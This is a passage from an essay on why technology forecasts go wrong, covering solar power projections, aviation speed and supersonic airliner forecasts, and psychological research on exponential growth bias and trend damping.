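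The two explanations overlap. China's fixed price had protected developers from low midday prices, and the reform removed that protection. BNEF also argues that governments slow construction because curtailment is rising and prices are falling. Most likely, the reform determined when Chinese construction would drop, and the midday surplus explains much of the drop that remains after excluding the rush. In the equation above, ε has fallen, because cheaper panels attract fewer buyers when the electricity they produce is also losing value.

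This ceiling applies to solar power without enough storage, so adding storage can raise it. BNEF expects the world to install 41% more battery power in 2026 than in 2025. Even so, Chase calculated that the new batteries could hold only about 43 minutes of peak output from the year's new panels. According to de l'Epine (2026), solar will probably meet more than 20% of electricity demand in over ten countries in 2026. BNEF's economic model projects that solar will supply just over 30% of the world's electricity by 2050. Chase expects the real figure to be higher, since both solar and storage have usually beaten the forecasts.

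If total capacity follows a logistic curve, annual additions peak at its inflection point, when capacity is half its ceiling. A peak in 2025, with capacity at 2,800 GW, would therefore imply a ceiling of 5,600 GW. The IEA expects capacity to exceed that by 2031. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the agency forecasts another 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031, which would bring the total to about 6,400 GW.

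### Do the flat forecasts deserve any credit?

The old forecasts deserve very little credit. Even after the fall, solar additions in 2026 will be about six times the 90 GW that the 2018 edition projected for 2035. A forecaster who says every year that growth is over will eventually be right about the direction, but by then may be wrong about the level by a factor of six.

The IEA deserves credit for insisting that growth depended on policy. In 2016 Frankl told reporters that low costs did not mean renewables could survive without policies, because of how electricity markets worked. Contrary to what his critics thought, falling costs had not made this worry obsolete. When the Chinese government withdrew the fixed price for solar power, construction dropped even though solar was already cheaper than coal.

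The agency's October 2025 warning was also good. It cut its forecast of renewable growth by 2030 from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW, which RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* attributes to American policy and China's auctions. Solar made up more than 70% of the reduction, according to the IEA's *Renewable electricity*. BNEF made its large cuts for 2026 a year later. This time the agency named a cause that other people could check, which it had not done for the flat lines in its old outlooks.

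The IEA and BNEF now both expect additions in 2030 to be within 1% of their 2025 level, and BNEF has cut its 2030 forecast by more than 200 GW since mid-2025. The Chinese industry association instead expects 881–1,044 GW AC in 2030, up from 580 GW in 2025, as TaiyangNews' *CPIA* reports. The IEA is forecasting a plateau again, but this time BNEF agrees and measured midday prices support the forecast. It could still be wrong again, mainly because of batteries.

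## Why did aviation forecasters miss both the start and the end of the rise in speed?

Aviation forecasters made two opposite mistakes, whereas the energy agencies repeated the same mistake about solar power for two decades. Shortly before the first airplane flights, eminent scientists argued that people would not fly. Sixty years later, governments and manufacturers planned for hundreds of supersonic airliners just as the rise in speed was ending.

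### The case against flight

In September 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that small flying machines have an advantage over large ones, because doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. He concluded that "the first successful flyer will be the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

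The geometry is correct, but a wing's lift also grows with the square of its speed:

lift ∝ wing area × speed²

A machine with every dimension doubled needs twice as much lift from each square metre of wing, so it has to fly √2 times as fast, or 41% faster. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, its engine must also deliver 41% more power per kilogram of aircraft. This makes large machines harder to build, but it doesn't show how large they can get. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer weighed about 340 kg with its pilot, and an Airbus A380 can take off at 575 tonnes. Newcomb conceded in his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* that his law only compares machines built "on the same model throughout".

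Newcomb also thought that a machine able to carry a person needed a new metal or a new force. He asked for a metal so light and rigid that a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. That implies a density at most 2.5 times that of water, slightly below aluminium's 2.7, but an aluminium sheet that thin isn't stiff. The Wrights didn't need such a metal because they got stiffness from the structure, bracing two cloth-covered wings with wooden struts and wires, like a bridge.

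His claim about the watchmaker was out of date when he made it. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 11 kg for roughly a kilometre.

In October 1903 Newcomb added that a flyer could not land safely. He wrote that only speed holds the machine up, and "Once he stops he falls a dead mass" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). He pictured a wing about three metres square moving at several hundred feet per second. The Flyer had five times that wing area and flew at about 50 km/h. Glider pilots had also been landing for years by tilting the wing upwards to get the same lift at a lower speed. Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896, and the Wrights made hundreds in 1902.

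Newcomb was more accurate about airships. The same geometry favours large airships, because lifting power grows with the cube of the dimensions and air resistance only with the square. He imagined one at least 800 feet long that would outpace any Atlantic liner. The *Hindenburg* of 1936 was 804 feet long and more than twice as fast as the liners.

*Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a New York Times editorial of 9 October 1903, mocked Langley's full-size machine as a "ridiculous fiasco" two days after it fell into the Potomac. According to IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*, the editorial reasoned that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to fly easily, and one with no wings ten thousand, human designers would need far longer. It estimated one to ten million years, as quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions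 about Aviation*. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

The editorial was partly a joke, but it assumed that designers improve machines more slowly than evolution improves birds. The Wrights had already tested about 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel within a couple of months in late 1901. Langley's engine produced 52 horsepower, over four times as much as the Wrights' engine, and weighed only slightly more, so his failure did not show that engines were too heavy.

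Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic too. In a Paris speech in November 1908, quoted in *Great Aviation Quotes*, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. That summer their glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. His guess was reasonable given that result, but the wind-tunnel tests gave him grounds to abandon it within months, whereas Newcomb ran no experiments that could have corrected his view.

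Even after the first flight, Newcomb's arguments were one reason Americans dismissed reports that the Wright brothers had flown, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*. After Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in stages in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's verdict that "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could not take people long distances by air. Even the Wrights underestimated the uses of their invention. *Another Hope Fading*, an early newspaper article, quotes them as expecting it to be valuable mainly in war and for reaching inaccessible places.

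### The speed record

The table lists selected official speed records for air-breathing aircraft, then three landmark flights by American rocket planes, starting with the X-1's first supersonic flight.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin | Propeller | 204 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Propeller | 709 |
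| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |
| 1947 | Bell X-1 | Rocket | 1,130 |
| 1956 | Bell X-2 | Rocket | 3,370 |
| 1967 | North American X-15 | Rocket | 7,274 |

Early forecasters underestimated speed as well. Around 1908 the astronomer William Pickering reasoned that the power an aircraft needs rises with the cube of its speed, so an aircraft that needed 30 horsepower to fly at 40 miles an hour would need 470 to fly at 100. Jules Védrines passed 100 miles an hour in 1912 with about 140 horsepower, because his aircraft was far more streamlined.

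The air speed record doubled about every 14 years from 1913 to 1939, but it rose only 6% in the last five years. A propeller blade spins while it moves forward with the aircraft, so its tip reaches the speed of sound well before the aircraft does, and shock waves then waste much of the engine's power. A forecaster who concluded in 1939 that speeds were levelling off would have been right about propeller aircraft, since the record for piston-engined aircraft has risen only about 13% since then. But the first jet aircraft flew in August 1939, four months after the Messerschmitt's record.

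A jet engine compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas backwards, which works well at speeds where propellers fail. The airspeed record doubled about every 11 years between 1945 and 1965, gained another 6% by 1976, and has not changed in the fifty years since.

Rocket planes carry their own oxygen, so they need no air intake. A bomber carried each one to high altitude and dropped it, and the rocket engine then burned for a few minutes at most. The trade magazine Missiles and Rockets (December 1956) reported that the X-15 rocket plane would explore speeds of 3,000 miles an hour, then 4,500, then more than 6,000. The X-15 reached 4,520 miles an hour in October 1967, and NASA retired it the following year.

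### Did ramjets reach their limit?

Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the rise in speed to ramjets, which supposedly reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on the aircraft's forward speed to compress the air. But the SR-71 had turbojets, which have compressors. At high speed, some air bypassed part of the compressor, so the engine worked partly like a ramjet, which may explain the confusion.

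Heat did limit the SR-71. When an aircraft brings oncoming air almost to rest, the air warms to

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. At high altitude, T is about 217 K, or −56 °C. At the record speed, Mach 3.3, the air reached the compressor at about 420 °C, just below the engine's limit of 427 °C.

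Ramjet aircraft can fly faster than that. Lockheed's unmanned X-7 passed Mach 4 in the 1950s. In 2004 NASA's unmanned X-43A reached Mach 9.6, about 11,000 km/h, with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. As early as 1960, Holzman reported in *Basic Research for National Survival* that the Air Force's research office had recommended studying engines for flight near Mach 7.

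The blog's other explanation, that no country wanted to pay for the next step, fits better. By the mid-1960s ballistic missiles could deliver bombs faster than any aircraft, and satellites could take photographs without risking a pilot.

### The Air Force trend curve

In a popular story about forecasting, the US Air Force plotted top speeds in 1953 and found that the curve reached orbital speed within about four years. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957. The earliest account seems to be *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine. According to Stine, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the curve to convince people that spaceflight was coming, and used it to predict that vehicles would reach orbital speed in late 1957. He wrote this more than three years after Sputnik and cited no document from 1953.

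The speeds Stine lists don't clearly point to 1957 as the year of orbital speed. By his dates, aircraft went from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to Mach 2 in 1952, and at the same doubling time they would reach orbital speed around 1985. Stine describes a steeper curve that becomes vertical in 1982. A hyperbola that ends in that year and passes through his aircraft speeds for 1903 and 1952 reaches orbital speed in 1966. If the second point is instead an unmanned American rocket that reached 8,300 km/h in 1949, the date moves to 1955. The Air Force officers could therefore have arrived at 1957 by choosing which vehicles to count, but anyone reconstructing the curve after Sputnik already knew what date it should produce.

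If the curve existed, it did not persuade everyone in the office. In December 1956, Colonel William Davis, one of the office's chiefs, wrote in Missiles and Rockets that it might take fifty years to put a person in space "with current missile concepts". Yuri Gagarin reached orbit on a converted missile in April 1961.

Other forecasts of the time went from far too slow to far too fast within a few years. Most of them appear in the introduction to Stine's essay.

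| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1957–58 (I. M. Levitt, planetarium director) | People in space by 1968, on the Moon about 2000 | 1961 and 1969 |
| 1958 (*Look* magazine) | People in orbit between 1970 and 1980 | 1961 |
| 1960 (*Look* magazine) | People in orbit by the end of 1961, on the Moon in 1967–69 | Correct |
| 1961 (Stine) | Nearly infinite speeds by 1982 | About 40,000 km/h |
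| 1973 (F. M. Esfandiary, futurist) | Aircraft reaching any place in under 40 minutes by the late 1980s | None built |

Stine admitted that he had no idea how a vehicle could reach nearly infinite speed, but he took the curve as evidence that a breakthrough was due. The writer Damien Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objected that the curve joined several unrelated technologies into one line. This is a good objection to the 1982 forecast, because each rise had come from a particular new engine and nothing guaranteed another. A less extreme extrapolation also fails. According to *Speculative Extrapolation* (2024), top vehicle speed grew three hundredfold between 1900 and 1960. If it had grown as much over the next sixty years, people would have been travelling at about 9 million km/h by 2020, more than two hundred times the speed of the Apollo crews.

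Engineers had meanwhile learned to distrust predictions of limits. In *Conservatives*, a report for the National Academy of Sciences, F. H. Clauser (1967) complained that engineers always proved too cautious and imagined "a natural barrier ahead". He was right about most earlier forecasts, but he wrote this in the year of the X-15's fastest flight, as the rise in speed was ending. Intel's forecasters made a similar mistake about clock speeds in 2000.

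### Forecasts of supersonic airliners

The cruising speed of passenger aircraft also rose steeply, from about 300 km/h for the Douglas DC-3 in 1936 to about 900 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958. Another tripling in 22 years would have meant 2,700 km/h in 1980. Boeing designed its supersonic airliner, the 2707, to fly at Mach 2.7, or roughly 2,900 km/h.

In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Agency estimated that airlines would buy 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. The British and French makers of Concorde, which flew at Mach 2, expected a market for 350 aircraft and collected about 100 options. Boeing had 122 reservations from 26 airlines for its own supersonic airliner when Congress ended the project's funding in March 1971. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, beginning in 1976, and the last one retired in 2003. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, made 55 passenger flights.

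The agencies and companies that published these forecasts wanted to build the aircraft, and an option to buy one cost an airline little. But Boeing also planned for supersonic travel in the rest of its business. It expected to sell about 400 of its slower 747s before faster aircraft displaced them, though it eventually built 1,574. It raised the 747's cockpit above the main deck partly so that airlines could later convert the planes into freighters with a door in the nose.

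### Why airliners stayed near Mach 0.85

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so parts of the flow become supersonic before the aircraft does. Above about Mach 0.85, the resulting shock waves raise drag steeply on a normal airliner. Swept wings delay this, but a supersonic aircraft can't avoid it. Concorde's lift at cruising speed was about 7 times its drag, compared with roughly 17 for a 747. It also weighed more per seat, and together these made it burn three to five times as much fuel per passenger.

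Heating limits the choice of materials. By the formula above, air brought to rest reaches −25 °C at Mach 0.85, about 117 °C at Mach 2 and 260 °C at Mach 2.7. Aluminium alloys can withstand Concorde's temperatures for years, but Boeing's faster design needed titanium, which costs more and is harder to shape.

A supersonic aircraft also creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government had aircraft produce 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. At the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which left mainly ocean routes.

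Each increase in speed also saves passengers less time than the one before. Over the roughly 5,550 km between London and New York, doubling the cruising speed from 450 to 900 km/h saves 6.2 hours, ignoring take-off and landing. The next doubling saves 3.1 hours, and the one after that 1.5. Getting to the airport takes just as long as before. If a supersonic ticket had cost $60 extra in 1965 and saved three hours, it would have made sense only for passengers who valued an hour at $20 or more. American factory workers then earned about $2.60 an hour.

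A forecaster in 1965 could have known most of this. Military aircraft had shown the drag and heating, and the results from Oklahoma City were available. Bo Lundberg, who headed Sweden's aeronautical research institute, had been warning for several years that booms would ruin the business. Convair had also sold only 37 of its 990, which it built to be slightly faster than rival jets but which burned more fuel.

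The forecaster could not have known that oil prices would quadruple in 1973–74. The price rise hurt Concorde badly but did not start its failure, because Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options in January 1973, nine months before the oil crisis began. The forecaster would also have struggled to foresee how cheap slower travel would become, because the large, efficient jet engines that made the 747 possible were still in development in 1965.

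### Progress after speed stalled

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 5 billion in 2025, so traffic doubled roughly every 14 years while cruising speed stayed the same. American airlines collected about 6 cents per passenger-mile on domestic flights in 1970 and about 14 cents in 2019. Since consumer prices rose more than sixfold, the real price fell by nearly two thirds. Competition after the US government deregulated fares in 1978 helped lower it, and so did better aircraft. New airliners in 2019 burned about 40% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1970.

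Boeing tested the demand for speed again in 2001, when it proposed the Sonic Cruiser, an airliner that would fly just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills. Boeing dropped the design in 2002 and developed the 787, which cruises at Mach 0.85.

### Supersonic projects in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound. Boom wants its airliner, Overture, to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 from around 2030. Boom has about 130 orders and pre-orders, almost the same number as Boeing had in 1971. It has spoken of a market for more than 1,000 aircraft. As of December 2026, nobody operates a supersonic airliner, and Boom has not yet flown Overture.

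The US ban on supersonic flight over land may end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift it and set a noise standard in its place. NASA's X-59, which first flew that October, is designed to reduce the sonic boom to a thump. Boom Supersonic plans to fly over land only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than at cruising altitude, so the shock waves from a plane flying at up to about Mach 1.15 in still air bend upwards before they reach the ground. Mach 1.15 is about 35% faster than today's airliners fly, and would save a little over an hour between New York and Los Angeles.

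## Which habits of judgement lead forecasters to the wrong stage?

Gordon Moore and the Wright brothers understood their technology as well as anyone but still misjudged how far it would advance. Psychologists have studied such errors in simpler tasks, usually by asking people to continue a growing series, and most people guess too low. But people promoting a project often forecast too much growth, and some institutions give forecasters reasons to stay close to the consensus.

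### Exponential growth bias

People tend to judge exponential growth as if it were nearly linear, an error known as exponential growth bias. The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiments on it in 1975. They showed participants five yearly values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them for an intuitive estimate of a later one. Often two thirds of the participants guessed less than a tenth of the correct value.

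Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summed up those results in a formula. If a series multiplies by e^b every year, people extend it as if it multiplied by

αe^(βb)

β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α is their general willingness to name large numbers. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw a table and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The example series multiplies by about 2.7 every year and reaches about 22,000 five years after the last value shown. With α at 1, a typical participant would predict about 400 from the table and 180 from the graph. At a β of 0.20, people treat a doubling time of two years as if it were ten, so they expect a quantity to double over a decade when it will grow 32-fold.

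People can underestimate exponential growth more when they see more data points. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven values and asked them to extrapolate it. For the series from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100, but the fitted results imply typical answers of about 780 from three values, 440 from five and 320 from seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people look at the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when more values cover the same stretch. If so, a forecaster who checks a trend every month may sense less growth than one who checks it every year.

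*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) looked for the bias outside the laboratory. It used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which people estimated the total repayment on a $1,000 loan repaid in twelve monthly instalments, and the interest rate this implied. Someone who answers $1,200 and 20% has overlooked that the debt shrinks every month. The true rate is about 35%. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the study allowed for many other differences. This is only a correlation, and the question tests familiarity with loans as well as with growth.

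In March 2020, when exponential growth was in the news every day, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans recruited online to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did.

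Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reports serious flaws in a founding study of exponential-growth bias that researchers still cite widely, and uses the study as an example of how easily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth. But there is other evidence for the bias. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, found that about a third of a representative US sample ignored compounding altogether.

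### Do warnings, training and logarithmic charts help?

Warnings alone have done little to correct the bias. Special instructions about exponential growth did not improve the answers in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments. In an ETH Zurich experiment described in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, knowing about the bias did not prevent it. In the second study by Lammers and colleagues, a three-sentence warning partly corrected the estimates, but it also included the fact that cases were doubling every three days, which the control group was not given. That figure may have helped more than the rest of the warning.

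Breaking the forecast into steps had a larger effect. In their third study, Lammers and colleagues told participants the current number of cases and the doubling time, then asked for the number 15 days later. Those who worked it out in three-day steps gave answers 2.7 times as high as those who guessed directly. Going year by year had made no difference in the 1970s experiments, where participants had to infer the growth rate from the data and applied the same low rate at every step. Steps therefore seem to help with the arithmetic once someone has the right rate, but not with finding it.

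People judge exponential growth better from doubling times than from percentages. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Zurich researchers described a country with 974 cases of a disease to groups of just over 100 people each and asked how many cases it would have after 30 days.

| Information given | Median answer | Correct answer | Share showing the bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% growth a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
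| Doubling every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| 26% growth a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

Adding 26% of the original number every day, without compounding, would give about 8,600 cases. The median answer of 15,000 is far closer to that than to a million.

Logarithmic charts can help too. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants extrapolated 20 epidemic charts each. They underestimated most on linear scales, particularly when the epidemic was advanced, and came closer to the correct values on logarithmic ones. A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. Training in such charts seems to work best for people already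 with a good mathematical education. A simple graphical aid that Levy and Tasoff tried did not help.

Another remedy is to invert the series so that it falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after five more years. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. Someone judging a technology by eye might therefore do better by looking at the falling cost of a computation than at the rising number of computations a dollar buys.

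People who misjudge exponential growth may not look for help, because they don't notice the error. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) found that people overrated both the accuracy of their answers to questions about exponential growth and their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet.

### Trend damping

People who extend a series by eye usually draw the trend flatter than it is, even when it is a straight line. Their forecasts lie below rising trends and above falling ones. Psychologists call this trend damping. In an early demonstration, Lawrence and Makridakis had 350 MBA students forecast from 18 series (*Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, 1989).

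The usual explanation for trend damping was that people start from the last data point and adjust too little for the trend. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested this against two alternatives. People might be averaging the trends they saw during the experiment, or they might have learned from life that trends tend to flatten.

Participants saw 50 past sales figures on a chart and clicked where they expected the next eight. Among the 662 participants analysed in the first experiment, forecasts were too low for the steeper curves but too high for curves that were already flattening strongly. The usual explanation, that people adjust too little from the last point, can't account for forecasts above a rising trend. In the second experiment, 243 participants forecast straight lines, with prizes for accuracy. They drew the steepest lines too flat and the shallowest too steep. They also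 drew the same line more steeply when the other lines they had seen were steep.

Participants might still have been only averaging what the experimenters had shown them, so Harvey and Reimers gave 965 other people a single series each. These people again damped the trend in straight and accelerating series. Their forecasts for flattening series were again too high, though this effect was weaker.

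Harvey and Reimers conclude that people mix the trend they see with the growth they are used to. A simple way to write this is

expected growth = w × observed growth + (1 − w) × usual growth

where w is the weight people give to the data. It is lower when the data are noisy, which fits the stronger damping that Harvey and Reimers found in noisy series. Suppose a planner is used to growth of 3% a year, sees a technology growing by 40%, and has a w of 0.7. The planner will expect 29% a year, or a 13-fold rise in ten years. At 40%, the rise would be 29-fold.

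Damping a trend, or forecasting less change than the trend implies, may be a sensible adaptation rather than a bias. When statisticians added damping to automatic forecasts of thousands of real series, the forecasts became more accurate at longer horizons. Experience also seems to affect how much people damp. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1983 experiment by Gideon Keren in which Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices from the same kind of table. The Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, damped the trend much less.

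But Harvey and Reimers inferred adaptation after ruling out other explanations, and did not measure the trends their participants had met in daily life. Their steepest curve rose only as a power of time, much more slowly than an exponential would over a long period. Damping seems a reasonable default for sales figures and prices. It becomes a bias when forecasters apply it to a technology that has doubled every two years for decades, unless they have a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

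### Known obstacles and unknown solutions

Specialists also tend to expect saturation because they know the obstacles to further growth but can't foresee solutions that nobody has invented. The lithography experts of 1977 made this mistake, but such stories are weak evidence because people mostly retell the cases where the predicted limit was overcome.

A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein shows how the error could arise. They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including a branch for all other problems, to which people assigned about 8% of cases. When the researchers removed several named causes, the share for "other" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. An engineer who lists the ways around an obstacle may likewise give too little weight to ways not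 on the list.

Energy experts' forecasts have often been too pessimistic about costs. In 2015 Ryan Wiser and colleagues asked 163 specialists about the future cost of wind power. Costs then fell far faster than the specialists had expected, and in a new survey in 2020, experts' forecast for the cost in 2050 was half the earlier one. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of energy costs with those of simple statistical models. The experts were too pessimistic about most technologies, and the models were more accurate.

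But the models' forecasts were also mostly too pessimistic, even though the models contain no knowledge of obstacles. And in the 2015 wind survey, a small group the researchers had identified as leading experts expected larger cost reductions than the others did. If knowing more about the obstacles were the main cause of the pessimism, the leading experts would have expected smaller reductions. The evidence supports the claim that experts underestimate progress in some fields, but there is much weaker evidence that they do so because they know about the obstacles.

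### Why other forecasts run ahead

Detailed knowledge can also make people too optimistic, especially about their own plans. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. The students had pictured the steps of the plan and given little thought to what might interrupt it. An inventor with a working prototype can make much the same mistake.

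Promoters also gain from optimistic forecasts. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 258 large transport projects in 2002 and found that nine in ten had cost more than forecast, with rail projects 45% over on average. The errors had not shrunk in seventy years, which is hard to explain if planners were making honest mistakes and learning from them. Flyvbjerg concluded that many planners had deliberately understated costs to win approval. The builders of supersonic airliners had a similar interest in large sales forecasts, though this doesn't show that they disbelieved the forecasts.

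A recent surge can also raise forecasts. Participants in Harvey and Reimers's study expected more growth from the same series when they had just seen other steep ones. In 2014, Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer reported a similar pattern in several decades of investor surveys. Investors expected the highest returns after share prices had risen, when actual returns were about to be lower. This is compatible with trend damping, because people can underestimate the trend in a few unusually good years and still forecast too much growth. Someone who extrapolated sequencing costs from 2007 to 2011 could have damped the trend considerably and still forecast costs that were far too low.

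Forecasters also assume that a technical success will spread at once. American cities had central power stations from the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, after owners had rebuilt factories laid out around a single steam engine. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, based on 15 technologies in 166 countries. The delay was shorter for newer technologies, and software doesn't require new factories, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly software spreads.

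### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, is credited with saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. There seems to be no systematic test of this popular saying. A test would need many dated forecasts of the same quantities at short and long horizons, to see whether the short-run forecasts are too high and the long-run ones too low.

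Linear thinking can produce the pattern in Amara's law, but only if the forecaster also expects too much growth at the start. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years. Someone who expects it to gain 1.5 a year will predict 7 after four years, when it will be 4, and 13 after eight years, when it will be 16. Someone who extends its initial growth in a straight line will be too low at both dates. Exponential growth bias can therefore explain why forecasters underestimate the long run, but their overestimate of the short run needs another cause, such as salesmanship or a failure to allow for the time adoption takes.

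The evidence for Amara's saying is mixed. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had experts check the list in 2002, and they judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. So Kahn and Wiener expected too much over a third of a century, although they were predicting inventions and Amara was talking about effects. Genomic medicine fits the first half of the saying. The energy agency's solar projections don't, since they were soon too low, and the supersonic forecasts were still too high after 25 years.

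### Incentives in forecasting institutions

Forecasters usually suffer less for being wrong along with everyone else than for being wrong alone. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after forecasts far from the consensus, even when they were equally accurate. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. But David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum reported in 1999 that economic forecasters strayed furthest from the consensus when they worked for the kinds of firm that gain most from publicity. A consultancy may therefore announce a takeoff when a bank or a ministry would not.

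Institutions also stay close to their own previous forecast. If a forecaster uses all the available information, nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the last one. William Nordhaus showed in 1987 that economic forecasts often fail this test, because one upward revision tends to follow another.

On a fast trend, such caution leads to a lasting error. Suppose the right forecast rises by 40% every year, and each year an agency moves its published figure halfway from last year's number to the right one. The ratio f of the published figure to the right one then settles where

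f = 0.5 × f/1.4 + 0.5

which gives f = 0.78. The agency raises its forecast by 40% a year and is still 22% too low every time. If it moves only a quarter of the way, it stays 46% too low. Small revisions make sense when each year's data are noisy, but a run of revisions in the same direction is a sign that they are too small. The energy agency's record on solar power looks like this, though the record alone can't show whether incentives or the agency's model caused it.

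### From novices to professionals

The experiments on exponential growth bias and trend damping used students and members of the public, who answered by intuition and sometimes had only 20 or 30 seconds. A professional can calculate ten doublings correctly and will often plot them on a logarithmic scale. *Judgment in forecasting* (Harvey, 2019) reports, based on surveys of practitioners, that forecasting by judgement alone has become considerably less common. Professionals therefore probably don't make the large numerical errors seen in the 1970s experiments.

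*Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes errors of arithmetic, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, which it can't. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* reports that the bias also appears among people with advanced mathematical training. Software extends whatever curve the forecaster chooses, so someone who expects growth to slow may still damp the trend by assuming a low ceiling or a falling growth rate. This is plausible, but the laboratory experiments did not test it.

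In studies of professionals, the direction of the error depends on the job. In 2009, Robert Fildes and colleagues analysed more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies, whose staff had adjusted many of the computer's forecasts by hand. Upward adjustments improved accuracy much less often than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism where novices would have damped the trend. The wind specialists were too pessimistic about costs, as AI forecasters have often been about benchmark scores. Readers of a professional forecast can check whether the same institution's earlier editions were too high or too low, rather than assume that the new one is too low.

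## How can the choice of measure hide or create a bend?

Even a forecaster with none of these habits can misjudge a trend, because the data may bend while progress continues, or stay straight while the sources of growth run out. Clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept rising, and airliners stopped getting faster while passenger traffic grew. The forecaster's judgment therefore depends heavily on which quantity they pick, though even a single quantity can mislead.

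### Scores that cannot pass 100%

A test score in percent has to flatten near 100%, however fast the test-takers improve. Converting the score to odds removes this limit. If p is the share of questions answered correctly, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The table follows a test-taker whose odds triple every year.

| Year | Odds | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds |
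| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | – | −2.20 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
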